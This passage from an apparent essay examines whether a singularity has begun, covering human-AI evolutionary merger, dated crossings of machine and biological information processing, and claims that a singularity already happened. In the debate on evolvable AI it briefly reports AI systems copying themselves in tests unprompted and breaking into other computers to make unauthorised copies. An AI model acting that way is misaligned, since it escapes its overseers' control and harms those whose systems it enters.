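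In most of the eight transitions, units that had reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only inside cells. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how selection favours cooperation, a division of labour and ways of suppressing conflict once the parts share a reproductive fate. The suppression can fail, as it does when a cancer cell multiplies at the expense of the body, although the cell's lineage usually dies when the body does.

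In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new individual on which natural selection acts. He calls the second kind transitions in individuality. They require that the new individuals vary, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. Beehives meet these conditions because they differ from one another and found new hives that resemble them.

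The distinction weakens the conclusion of Gillings and colleagues but does not refute it. Language changed how people stored and passed on information, but speakers could still have children without merging into a new individual. Digital technology could be a similar transition. However, the fused organism that Gillings and colleagues identify with the singularity would have to be a new individual, so the stricter test applies to that outcome.

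Biologists disagree about whether human societies already qualify as organisms. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) discusses the idea that society is becoming an organism with people as its parts. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the question, describes a rival proposal that the organism is a closed group of people together with its culture, and that it appeared more than half a million years ago. Rainey rejects the analogy between a society and a hive because hives produce offspring hives that resemble them, and societies don't reproduce in this way. When one society expands and displaces another, he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. If he is right, Gillings and colleagues are wrong to treat human society as an existing superorganism that digital technology is joining.

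### Do people and machines reproduce as one?

Rainey thinks a person and an AI device could become a single evolutionary individual more easily than a whole society could. The partners wouldn't need to be related, and the microbes that merged into complex cells weren't related either. But they would need a reliable way to pass their partnership on to the next generation.

A laboratory experiment shows how an outside rule can supply this. Rainey's colleagues put two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain took over every community after 35 rounds because it grew slightly faster. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, which looked yellow, both strains survived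 because selection on the communities overcame the green strain's growth advantage.

The human equivalent would be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents onto their children's devices. Person-device pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their characteristics, so natural selection could act on them. Rainey sees a rudimentary version of this in parents handing down phones with their apps still installed. He expects that after enough selection, people would depend on their devices and the law would eventually become unnecessary. The bacterial experiment doesn't test that last step, because the researchers were still choosing the survivors and doing the copying when it ended. However, mathematical models suggest that such partnerships can learn to manage without help.

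People and machines don't meet the conditions today. People have children with or without AI, and a child doesn't usually inherit an AI system shaped by its parents. Online dating affects who has children with whom, but couples who met online could have met in other ways, and they don't need a dating app to have children.

The machines also fail the test. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes today's large language models as systems that persist without producing descendants. Companies retrain and update them, and improvements carry over from one version to the next, but the models do not reproduce in the Darwinian sense. Like tools and language, they can change which human traits succeed without becoming part of a new individual. Rainey says a new individual could arise if AI systems formed lineages of their own and entered partnerships with people, or if AI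 became an inherited part of how children develop.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg also leave the outcome open, calling the question speculative. A press release on the paper from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, adds that a merger of humans and AI will depend less on the technology than on how governments and institutions shape people's relationship with it.

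Genetic dependence would also take a long time to appear. *Pan-Evo*, an article on the evolution of information, suggests that people who leave more thinking to AI might slowly lose brain functions that take a lot of resources to maintain. But the relevant gene variants are usually rare and recessive, so the change could take thousands of generations. At 25 years per generation, even 2,000 generations would take 50,000 years, so human genes are unlikely to show signs yet of a transition that began with digital technology.

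### Competition, and machines that need people

The other outcome, competition, requires machines that reproduce with inherited variation and whose success doesn't depend on what people want from them. It could happen even if people kept reproducing on their own. Szathmáry, one of the theory's two founders, has considered how. In *Evolvable AI*, he, Müller and Steels distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which AI systems get copied, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. They write that evolvable AI "may soon emerge", so they don't treat the transition as having already happened.

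The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. He calls today's systems domesticated rather than feral. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without being explicitly told to, and have broken into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution", and say that evolvable systems "may just be at the first steps". Their main argument for acting now is that waiting could be catastrophic. That would be a reason for caution even if the ecosystem scenario had not begun, so it isn't evidence that it has.

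A common objection is that machines can't take over from people while they depend on people for electricity and parts. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't succeed humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help, and keep getting better at it. Gillings and colleagues reply that an animal without food can't reproduce either. This reply is only partly convincing, because an animal normally finds its own food, while a computer relies on people to run mines, chip factories and power stations.

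A better reply is that viruses evolve rapidly and can do their hosts great harm, even though they can't build cells and need their hosts' machinery to make copies. Software that spread by itself between computers could likewise evolve and compete with the people still building them. Dependence doesn't rule out a merger either, since mitochondria depend completely on the cells around them. But it does count heavily against replacement, because software that destroyed the society maintaining its hardware would soon stop running unless robots had taken over the maintenance.

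### Earlier versions, and a transition without a date

Kurzweil told a similar story in 2005 on a larger scale. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where the important information is:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neural activity.
4. Technology, with information in the designs of hardware and software.
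5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. The spread of intelligence through the matter and energy of the universe.

Each epoch uses the methods of the one before it to create the next. Evolution through DNA produced brains, for example, and brains then produced technology.

In this scheme, the singularity begins with the fifth epoch, which Kurzweil in 2005 expected to be several decades away. Most of the examples that Gillings and colleagues give belong to the fourth, such as automated trading systems, which run outside the human brain. Cochlear implants, which send signals directly to a deaf person's auditory nerve, are closer to a merger of brain and machine, and Kurzweil counted computerized neural implants as a first step. So far they mostly restore abilities that other people already have, whereas the fifth epoch is supposed to take people beyond the limits of the brain.

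Others think it is a mistake to look for a starting date. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe the singularity as a long process in which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology, beginning when our ancestors started making tools about 2.5 million years ago. They attribute its acceleration to a feedback loop in which knowledge lets people change their surroundings, and the changed surroundings present new problems that demand more knowledge. Farming, for instance, provided a steadier supply of food but led to larger settlements, which had to store goods, manage waste and divide labour. On this account the process has certainly begun, but that gives no more reason to announce it in 2026 than in the seventeenth century. Veitas and Weinbaum suggest that the scientific revolution may have felt much the same.

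Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, also sees the singularity as a continuation of older trends. Biological evolution builds new abilities out of existing parts, and technology recombines existing inventions, so both can accelerate. But Erden reserves the word "singularity" for a future period in which major breakthroughs arrive within very short times and change the human condition within a lifetime. This definition allows acceleration to be ancient without implying that the singularity began in the Stone Age. Erden also held that the AI of early 2025 could not drive such a period, partly because it lacked continual learning, which Bostrom also finds missing. AI's mathematical discoveries since then count against the broader claim that such systems can't advance knowledge, though continual learning is a separate ability.

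The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson thinks a singularity may be under way but doubts that it is special. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), he compares systems by the energy that flows through each gram per second, which he takes as a measure of complexity. Stars score low, living things higher, and modern societies and machines higher still. The origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the birth of language were also breakthroughs on this rising curve, so he sees no evidence that the rise of machines is unique.

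His measure is a poor guide to information processing, since his figures give a military jet a score more than 300 times as high as a laptop's. But his historical point doesn't depend on the measure. If there have been many singularities, another would be important without ending human affairs as we know them.

### Adding, merging and replacing

The claim that information processing is passing to machines can mean three things. Machines can add processing that nobody did before. They can merge with people, so that the two do a task together. Or they can replace people or institutions, who then stop doing the task. Only replacement fits the word "passing" exactly.

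Gillings and colleagues don't sort their examples in this way, but most of them are easy to place.

| Function | Before | What machines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing skids when braking | Drivers pumped the pedal | Mostly replaced the driver's skill |
| Executing stock-market trades | Traders and brokers | Replaced much of their work, though people still own the funds and set the goals |
| Introducing future spouses | Friends, families, workplaces and chance | Replaced some introductions, while people still choose |
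| Hearing with a cochlear implant | A working inner ear | Merged with the brain, which still interprets the signal |
| Choosing videos for each of billions of viewers | Nobody, at that scale | Mostly added |

The table contains real replacements, including some in social systems. For example, traders shouting on a stock exchange floor were a social way of processing information, and algorithms now do much of that work. But a list of particular functions can't show what has happened to information processing as a whole, and it would be easy to write a longer list of things that people still do.

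Earlier transitions mostly added new methods to old ones. People who read and write still talk, and their cells still copy DNA. The change from RNA to DNA genomes comes closest to a complete replacement, but many viruses still have RNA genomes and our own cells use RNA constantly. If this pattern holds, digital systems will take over some functions and leave most biological processing where it is.

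If humans merged with machines, the question would be harder to answer, because the combined system would do the processing. Kurzweil forecasts that brains will lose nothing, but that the nonbiological part of our intelligence will outgrow them. He also says that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". Calling them human would mean that no processing had passed from humans to anything else, but you could still ask how much of the thinking happens in brains and how much in machines.

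Chaisson suggests that people and machines might coexist without merging and without either dominating the other. Veitas and Weinbaum expect biological structures to survive, though they expect technology to shape them more than natural evolution does. A merged organism would not have to be a superhuman mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that people and AI together could count as one evolutionary individual without being a single thinker. A complex cell, for example, is one individual made from two microbes, and it doesn't think. Such a merger could satisfy Gillings and colleagues without meeting Vinge's definition of the singularity.

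Machines' share of information processing can rise without machines replacing people. Suppose that people process 100 units of information a year and machines process 1. Some decades later, people still process 100 units, but machines process 900. The machines' share has risen from about 1% to 90%. To show that processing had passed from people to machines, you would also need to find that people were doing less of it.

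## How much of the world's information processing do machines do?

Machines do almost all or almost none of the world's information processing, depending on what you count and what you compare them with. The internet carries thousands of times as many bits as human speech, but only about a billionth as many as bacteria exchange in chemical signals. Storage, computation and transmission also have to be totaled separately, because nobody has a way to convert between stored bytes, calculations and transmitted bits.

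Living things process roughly the same amount of information from one century to the next, while machines process more every year. The most useful result of each calculation is therefore the year when machines process as much as a particular group of living things.

### The inventory of 1986 to 2007

Most estimates for machines start from *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies over 21 years. It measured storage as the capacity of all existing devices, full or empty, and communication as the information people sent or received. Both were expressed in bytes after the best possible compression, so that saving a photograph in a wasteful format doesn't make it count for more. It measured computation as the total instructions per second that the world's general-purpose computers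 could carry out.

| Activity | Amount in 2007 | Yearly growth, 1986–2007 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2.9 × 10^20 bytes | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 6.5 × 10^19 bytes in the year | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Broadcasting | 1.9 × 10^21 bytes in the year | 6% | 12 years |
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second | 58% | 1.5 years |

The clearest crossover in their data is between two human technologies. They estimate that digital storage overtook analogue storage, such as paper, film and tape, in 2002, a date that History of Information's *The Digital Age Begins* treats as the start of the digital age. By 2007, 94% of stored information was digital. This was a change of medium and doesn't show how machines compare with brains or cells. In a 2011 press release from the University of Southern California, Hilbert called the totals "minuscule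 compared to the order of magnitude at which nature handles information".

### Storage

Five years later, Hilbert co-wrote the paper by Gillings and colleagues that describes a major evolutionary transition under way. They write in the abstract that digital information "has reached a similar magnitude to information in the biosphere", but their own figures contradict this.

One estimate puts digital storage at about 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) calculates the DNA in living things by multiplying the number of cells in each group of organisms by the average length of its genome. Bacteria and similar microbes have about 5 × 10^30 cells with 3.2 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) each, or 1.6 × 10^37 base pairs in total. Plants have far fewer cells but much longer genomes, and total 3.6 × 10^37. The total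 for all life is 5.3 × 10^37, give or take 3.6 × 10^37. At four base pairs to a byte, this is about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes.

All the DNA on Earth therefore holds about 2.65 × 10^15 times as much information as all digital devices held in 2014.

The abstract would be more accurate if "the biosphere" meant human genomes. One copy of the genome of each of the 7.2 billion people then alive comes to about 10^19 bytes, and digital devices stored about 500 times as much. Extrapolating backwards from 2007 at Hilbert and López's 23% annual growth rate suggests that the total amount of recorded information, most of it still analogue, overtook the amount in living people's genomes around 1990.

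To find when digital storage would match all DNA, divide the logarithm of the gap by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Gillings and colleagues give growth of 30 to 38% a year:

- At 38%, 15.42 / 0.140 = 110 years, which leads to 2124.
- At 30%, 15.42 / 0.114 = 135 years, which leads to 2149.

They report only the 110-year estimate. At the 23% annual growth that Hilbert and López measured for digital and analogue storage together, it would take 171 years.

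Errors in the amounts matter much less than errors in the growth rate. Gillings and colleagues' figure for 2014 looks too high. If Hilbert and López's total for 2007 grew by 30 to 38% a year, it would have reached 1.8 to 2.8 × 10^21 bytes by 2014, about half that figure. Correcting this would delay the crossing by only two to four years. Even if the world had a third as much DNA as Landenmark and colleagues estimate, the crossing would come only about four years earlier.

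Growth at that rate for more than a century is hard to believe. The world's DNA weighs about 50 billion tonnes, and one gram of it holds nearly as much information as all human technology did in 2007. Even if engineers could build devices that stored information as densely as DNA, matching the biosphere would take about six tonnes of them per person.

Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, pointed out that unlimited exponential growth would, by 2342, produce more bits than the universe has particles. He fitted two curves to figures and forecasts of data production for 2006 to 2012. An exponential curve matched them closely, and an S-shaped curve that levels off at 13.2 × 10^21 bytes a year matched them slightly better. Seven data points are too few to trust that ceiling. But an extrapolation to 2124 also deserves little trust, because both curves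 fit the same data and predict very different futures.

The size of the gap also depends on whether copies count. Hilbert and López compressed the data they counted, while Landenmark and colleagues counted every base pair in every cell as a separate piece of information. A field of wheat contains nearly the same genome billions of times, and a compression program would reduce it to one genome and a list of differences. Landenmark and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that even two identical organisms interact with their surroundings differently. That is a good reason to count both when measuring what organisms do, but a weaker one when measuring how much information they store.

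If we instead count one genome per species, and generously assume a trillion species with a gigabyte of DNA each, the total would be 10^21 bytes. Digital storage had already passed that by 2014. The date when digital storage overtakes DNA therefore shifts by more than a century depending on whether we count copies.

The same decision explains a disagreement about how much information the DNA in a human body holds. Hilbert and López note that the DNA in one adult can store more than all the world's devices could in 2007. Gillings and colleagues cite their work to support the statement that digital storage vastly exceeds the DNA of an adult. Both statements can be true only if Hilbert and López counted the copy of the genome in every cell and Gillings and colleagues counted the genome once, as about 1.5 gigabytes.

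Human memory is a more natural comparison than DNA for judging whether machines are taking over from people. Gillings and colleagues put the capacity of a brain at about 10^12 bytes. For 7.2 billion people, that comes to 7.2 × 10^21 bytes, slightly more than their figure for digital storage in 2014. At their growth rates, digital storage passed the total for human brains in 2015, or by 2019 if the lower starting figures are right. The brain estimate is rough because nobody knows exactly how brains store memories, but at these growth rates even a tenfold error would move the date by less than ten years.

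At the other extreme, César Hidalgo counts all physical order as information, including the arrangement of molecules in a leaf or a shoe. In Scientific American's *How Much Information Can Earth Hold?*, he estimates that Earth contains about 10^44 bits, mostly in living matter. Digital storage in 2014 was about 4 × 10^22 bits, so by this count it would overtake that total between 2167 and 2202.

### Computation

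Gillings and colleagues also write that artificial processing has "matched the rates at which living things process information". They base this on comparing all the world's general-purpose computers with a single human brain. They cite estimates that a brain performs between 10^15 and 10^17 synaptic operations (signals passed from one nerve cell to another) a second. The world's computers carried out more than 10^18 instructions a second in 2007. Hilbert and López made the same comparison using the maximum number of nerve impulses, and found that computers equalled one brain in 1999 and 64 brains in 2007, about a hundred-millionth of the number of people alive that year.

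A fair comparison would count all eight billion human brains, which by the same estimates together perform between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^26 synaptic operations a second.

Computers have also improved greatly since 2007, especially the specialised chips that run AI. The research group Epoch AI measures these chips in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that it rates at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that, if installation takes three months, about 16 million were running. Those 16 million can perform about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second.

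The world's AI chips matched somewhere between 320,000 and 32 million human brains in the number of operations, though not in what they could achieve with them. This is between 1/25,000 and 1/250 of the operations that all human brains do.

The gap is closing much faster than the one in storage. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, AI chips would match all human brains between 2031 and 2036. At the 58% annual growth that Hilbert and López measured for ordinary computers, that would happen between 2038 and 2048.

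Epoch AI's figures leave out ordinary computers and phones, but including them hardly changes the result. If general-purpose computing had kept growing by 58% a year, it would have reached about 2.4 × 10^22 instructions a second by the end of 2025. Adding this to the total for AI chips would make the crossing about seven months earlier at the faster rate.

There are reasons to expect growth to slow. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks computing power can't keep growing at its recent pace for long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

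Electricity is another limit. Matching the lower estimate for human brains would take about 4 billion H100-equivalents. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, 4 billion would need about 4.5 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity consumption today. More efficient chips would reduce this, but today's chips are still far less efficient than human brains, which use about 20 watts each, or about 0.16 terawatts in total.

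#### Why a chip operation is not a synaptic event

All of these dates depend on counting one operation on a chip as equal to one event at a synapse. The chip operation is an addition or multiplication of two short numbers. A synapse may or may not release chemicals when a nerve impulse reaches it. The effect on the next cell depends on the timing, where the synapse sits and how active it has been recently. The event can also change the strength of the synapse, which is part of how brains learn.

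Reproducing all of this might take a chip thousands of operations. If most of the detail doesn't matter for thought, one or two might be enough. If a synaptic event is worth a thousand chip operations, machines would overtake all human brains combined about 7 years later at the faster growth rate and 15 years later at the slower one, somewhere between the late 2030s and the early 2060s.

The figure for chips is also a maximum. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy because it is based on the chips' specifications. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) checked its calculations against tests of language models, in which chips appeared to reach about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated speed for moving data. Chips often sit idle until data arrives from memory.

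Counting operations can also understate progress, because it leaves out improvements such as faster memory. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

#### Computation in all living things

Landenmark and colleagues estimated the whole biosphere's information processing from the speed at which cells transcribe DNA, or copy it into RNA, which is the first step in making a protein. The enzyme that does this reads about 30 base pairs a second. Multiplying 30 by the 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs on Earth gives about 10^39 operations a second, about 3 × 10^16 times what the AI chips could do at the end of 2025.

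This figure is an upper limit that life can't come close to. It assumes that cells transcribe all their DNA at once, but even in a well-fed laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli*, about a quarter of the genes are active at a time. Landenmark and colleagues acknowledge this and think the share is much lower in nature. The calculation also assumes that a separate enzyme is working on every base pair, although each enzyme covers several dozen. In their abstract, Landenmark and colleagues claim only that life exceeds 10^24 operations a second.

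If AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would reach 10^24 by 2029 and 10^39 in about 2065. If they grew by 58% a year, they would reach 10^24 by 2033 and 10^39 in about 2109. Nobody has measured how much transcription goes on in nature, so we can learn almost nothing about machines from a date in this range. Transcription is also strange to compare with a computer's work, because a cell that copies the same gene a thousand times has mostly made a thousand copies of the instructions for one protein.

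### Transmission

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, compared how much information organisms send one another with how much machines transmit. For both people and microbes, they multiplied the number of communicators by the number of partners each has, the share of time each spends communicating, and the bits per second that pass between a pair.

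| Input | People talking | Microbes signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Communicators | 8 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Partners of each | 10 | 6 |
| Share communicating at any moment | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Bits per second between a pair | 39 | 0.0001 |
| Total, in bits per second | 3 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

The figure of 39 bits a second for human speech comes from a study of 17 languages. The microbes counted are those in biofilms, the slimy layers that cover surfaces such as wet stones, and each exchanges chemical signals only with its immediate neighbours. Lingam and colleagues assume that 40% of the cells are active and that these spend 1% of their time signalling. At 0.0001 bits a second, a pair of microbes takes nearly three hours to exchange one bit, but microbes are so numerous that together they transmit trillions of times as much information as human speech.

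One estimate for machines uses consumer internet traffic, which was 1.5 × 10^21 bytes in 2017, or 3.8 × 10^14 bits a second. That was already more than a thousand times the rate for human speech. If traffic grew by 26% a year, it would overtake the rate for microbes around 2113.

The last two inputs for microbes are the most uncertain. Some experiments and models suggest that *E. coli* can take in information at up to 0.01 bits a second. That rate would delay the crossing by 20 years. If microbes transmitted ten thousand times less than estimated, the crossing would come 40 years earlier, in the 2070s. Lingam and colleagues warn that growth of 26% may not last, and their total leaves out signals between the cells of plants and animals. For both reasons, the date is more likely to be too early than too late.

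#### When did machines pass human speech?

Broadcasting passed human speech first. In 2007, people received 1.9 × 10^21 bytes from television and other broadcasts, or 4.8 × 10^14 bits a second, about 1,500 times the figure for speech. Broadcasting grew so slowly that it must already have delivered hundreds of times as much information as speech in 1986, when the data begin.

Two-way telecommunication, which includes telephone calls and the internet, carried 1.6 × 10^13 bits a second in 2007, about 50 times as much as speech. If it had grown at a constant 28% a year, it would have passed speech in 1991. That date is probably too early, because traffic grew faster once the internet spread, and the later 1990s are more likely. Telephone calls still made up much of the traffic then, so the internet alone probably passed speech around 2000.

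These dates are weaker evidence that people are losing ground than they seem, because part of the machines' lead comes from measuring human speech by its content and machine traffic by its signal. Lingam and colleagues count only the linguistic content of a face-to-face conversation, at 39 bits a second. If the same two people talk by telephone, the network transmits the sound of their voices, which takes thousands of bits a second even after compression, and video takes far more. Counting the faces, gestures and tones of voice that people take in when they talk would raise the human total and delay the crossing.

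Much of what machines transmit is also human communication. A film sent to a million homes is counted a million times, but it is still people showing something to other people, and it does not require anyone to talk less. Most of this transmission therefore adds to human information processing rather than merging with it or replacing it.

### Words

Counting words avoids part of this problem because it measures people and machines in the same unit. Language models read and write tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Thompson (2026), a commentator on AI, estimates that people speak about 13,000 words a day and write about 3,000. For 8.3 billion people, that is about 176 trillion tokens a day, or 2 billion a second.

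In a February 2024 post quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*, Altman said that OpenAI generated 100 billion words a day and that all people generated 100 trillion, a thousand times as many. Two years later, Thompson projected that the output of all AI models would overtake that of people by June 2026, assuming that AI output grows tenfold every year.

In May 2026, Epoch AI cited an estimate that all AI providers together process 5 billion tokens a second, which is the best figure for checking his projection. That is two and a half times what people say and write, but it includes the text that models read as well as the text they produce, and a model summarising a long report reads far more than it writes.

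In Epoch AI's example requests, models read eight tokens for every one they write. If this ratio held everywhere, AI was writing about 0.6 billion tokens a second, a little over a quarter of the human total. Thompson assumes a ratio of three to one, which would put AI's output at 1.25 billion tokens a second, or about 60%. Machines had not overtaken people by May under either assumption.

They may have done so since. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the crossing would fall between August and December 2026, but growth may have been slower. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic from software developers using Google's models rose by 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, which is roughly a fourfold increase a year. If all AI output grew at that rate, the crossing would fall between September 2026 and April 2027.

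Even before then, the chips could have produced more words than people did. Epoch AI calculated that if the world's most recent Nvidia chips had all run one large open model at the end of 2025, they could have written 20 billion tokens a second when given short inputs, ten times the human total. With very long inputs, such as a whole code base, the figure was only 0.5 billion.

Equal numbers of words wouldn't mean equal amounts of thinking or influence. Many AI tokens are intermediate reasoning, which models write before answering and hardly anyone reads. Thompson says that reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per request as other models. He counts these reasoning tokens but not human thinking. Counting only finished answers would put the crossing later.

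### The crossing dates

The dates below run from before 1986 to the early 2200s. Those up to 2019 are measurements or short extrapolations, while those after 2030 assume decades of steady exponential growth. The latest are calculations more than forecasts.

Comparisons with people generally give much earlier dates than comparisons with all life. Some rows support the claim that machines already process more information than living things, while others support the opposite. Whether such a flexible measure can serve as a sign of the singularity is a separate problem.

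| What machines do | Compared with | Machines' amount relative to it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | All human speech | 1,500 times (2007) | Before 1986 |
| Storing information, including analogue | One genome for each living person | 500 times (2014, digital only) | About 1990 |
| Two-way telecommunication | All human speech | 50 times (2007) | 1990s |
| General-purpose computing | One human brain | 64 times (2007) | 1999 |
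| Internet traffic | All human speech | 1,200 times (2017) | Probably about 2000 |
| Digital storage | Analogue storage | 16 times (2007) | 2002 |
| Digital storage | One genome per species, on generous assumptions | 5 times (2014) | By 2014 |
| Digital storage | The memory of all human brains | 0.7 times (2014) | 2015–2019 |
| Writing by AI models | All words that people speak and write | 0.3 to 0.6 times (May 2026) | August 2026 – April 2027 |
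| AI chips' operations | Synaptic operations in all human brains | 1/25,000 to 1/250 (end of 2025) | 2031–2048 |
| AI chips' operations | Transcription of all DNA at once | 3 × 10^−17 (end of 2025) | 2065–2109 |
| Internet traffic | Signals between microbes | 7 × 10^−10 (2022) | About 2113 |
| Digital storage | All DNA in all cells | 4 × 10^−16 (2014) | 2124–2149 |
| Digital storage | All physical order on Earth, mostly in living matter | 4 × 10^−22 (2014) | 2167–2202 |

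## Are the indicators so loose that they were met long ago?

Several writers accept most of the usual signs of a singularity and conclude that it began long ago, at dates ranging from about 1500 to 1800. If the signs were already present in 1900, finding them in 2026 doesn't show that anything new has started.

### Shalizi's checklist

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), that the singularity has already happened and "we call it 'the industrial revolution' or 'the long nineteenth century'". In his view it was over by the end of 1918. He went through six signs of a singularity and judged that all of them had been met.

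His first indicator is technology that grows exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses can't extrapolate it far ahead. The nineteenth century qualifies, since nobody in 1800 could have worked out from the steam engine that people would be sending messages by radio a hundred years later. He also lists a disorienting change in how people live, think and organise themselves. That happened in the nineteenth century too, although the change didn't stop in 1918. World output per person at least tripled between 1800 and 1900 and then rose almost tenfold by 2000, according to figures by the economist Brad DeLong quoted in David Perell's essay *The Singularity is Here*.

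The "annihilation of the age-old constraints of space and time" exaggerates a real change. Railways cut journeys from days to hours, and telegraph cables carried news across the Atlantic in minutes instead of weeks.

Of the indicators, the "fusion of humanity and machines" fits the nineteenth century worst. Looms set the pace of a mill worker's day, but nothing in a nineteenth-century factory resembled the merger of brains and computers that Kurzweil has in mind. The indicator fits only if "fusion" means dependence, and people have depended on tools since the Stone Age.

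Shalizi's most original item is the creation of vast, inhuman systems of information processing, communication and control, by which he means markets and modern bureaucracies. A tax office, for example, reduces each household to a few entries on a form. Clerks apply fixed rules to the entries and produce a demand for payment that no single clerk decided on. Shalizi grants that such systems aren't intelligent in the way people are, but he calls them "ceaselessly calculating" and thinks they treat even the people who make them up as disposable.

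This item bears on the claim that information processing is passing from living beings and societies to machines. If what matters is that impersonal systems make decisions that individuals used to make, much of that happened in the nineteenth century. But clerks and traders still did nearly all the processing in their heads. No office in 1900 had a machine that could read a form and apply the rules by itself. So Shalizi's objection applies to the general complaint that inhuman systems control our lives, but not to a measure of how much processing machines do.

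His last item is the tendency of these systems to expand and draw in more of the world. Nineteenth-century markets and states certainly expanded, but the Roman Empire and the Catholic Church had too, so this sign doesn't even distinguish the nineteenth century from earlier periods.

In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) offers an answer to the Roman problem. He describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents with superhuman powers, which people built for their own convenience and can't be sure of controlling. He argues that they differ from Rome because people can copy them almost anywhere, as they copy machines. Denmark and South Korea, for example, have little in common except a similar kind of state and economy, and both are rich. Runciman calls the transformation these agents brought about "the First Singularity" and thinks AI may bring a second.

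Runciman's version is harder to dismiss than Shalizi's because it includes something superhuman. He more or less accepts that a collective of people can count, which Vinge's definition has to rule out, but he is unsure whether states and corporations have minds.

### Did everybody miss it?

The science fiction writer Terry Bisson puts the steepest part of the curve later. "The Singularity has already happened. We missed it," he wrote in an editorial for the magazine Postscripts. He says the curve began to rise about 500 years ago, shot up around 1900 and has since flattened into an S. His evidence is his mother's life. When she was born in Kentucky, the nearest city, thirty miles away, was a night's trip by steamboat, and newspapers came by boat once a week. As an adult she flew to New York in three hours, and two weeks before she died she had a phone call from Thailand.

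He treats everything since then as refinement. He says the moon rocket was already in the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the internet was in the telephone and the television. But by that reasoning, the aeroplane was already in the kite and the gramophone in the music box, so his mother saw nothing new either. He also says that computers will never tell us anything we haven't told them to tell us, but the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are evidence against this. His better evidence is that some things did stop changing, such as the trip to the city, which has taken an hour ever since his uncle bought a Ford.

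Perell argues more directly for a past singularity. He removes artificial intelligence from a dictionary definition and keeps the "dramatic and irreversible change". He describes a feedback loop in which cheaper transport widened markets, wider markets encouraged invention, and some inventions made transport cheaper still. This resembles Good's loop, except that people did all the inventing. But Perell dates the start both to the end of the sixteenth century and to the Industrial Revolution, about two hundred years later. Without artificial intelligence in the definition, he has no way to choose between the two dates.

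A short reply to Shalizi in The New Atlantis objects that a singularity that can happen without our noticing, or that people can argue about afterwards, isn't the one its believers hope for. That is a fair point about a completed singularity, but not about one that has only begun, because in Vinge's soft takeoff people might disagree for years about when it started. A reader's comment under the reply raises a stronger objection by quoting Vinge's remark that superhumanity is the essence of the singularity, since Shalizi's checklist has no item for a mind better than ours.

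### Bad signs or an earlier singularity?

Shalizi and Bisson have a good case under the definition that Ulam attributed to von Neumann, because human affairs did not continue in their familiar form between 1750 and 1950. Anyone who uses this definition should probably accept that a singularity has already happened, and that whatever is happening in 2026 is either a second one or a late stage of the first. The nineteenth century doesn't qualify under Good's and Vinge's definitions, yet it shows the signs on Shalizi's list, so those signs are poor guides to what they meant by the term.

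The choice between these readings hardly matters for whether a singularity has begun *now*. A sign that was present in 1900, 1950 and 2000 would have been present in 2026 whether or not a singularity was starting, so someone who thought the claim 10% likely before noticing it should still think it 10% likely afterwards. A change relative to the world that the Industrial Revolution made, such as growth that is fast even by twentieth-century standards, could shift that estimate.

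### Why the curve always points to the present

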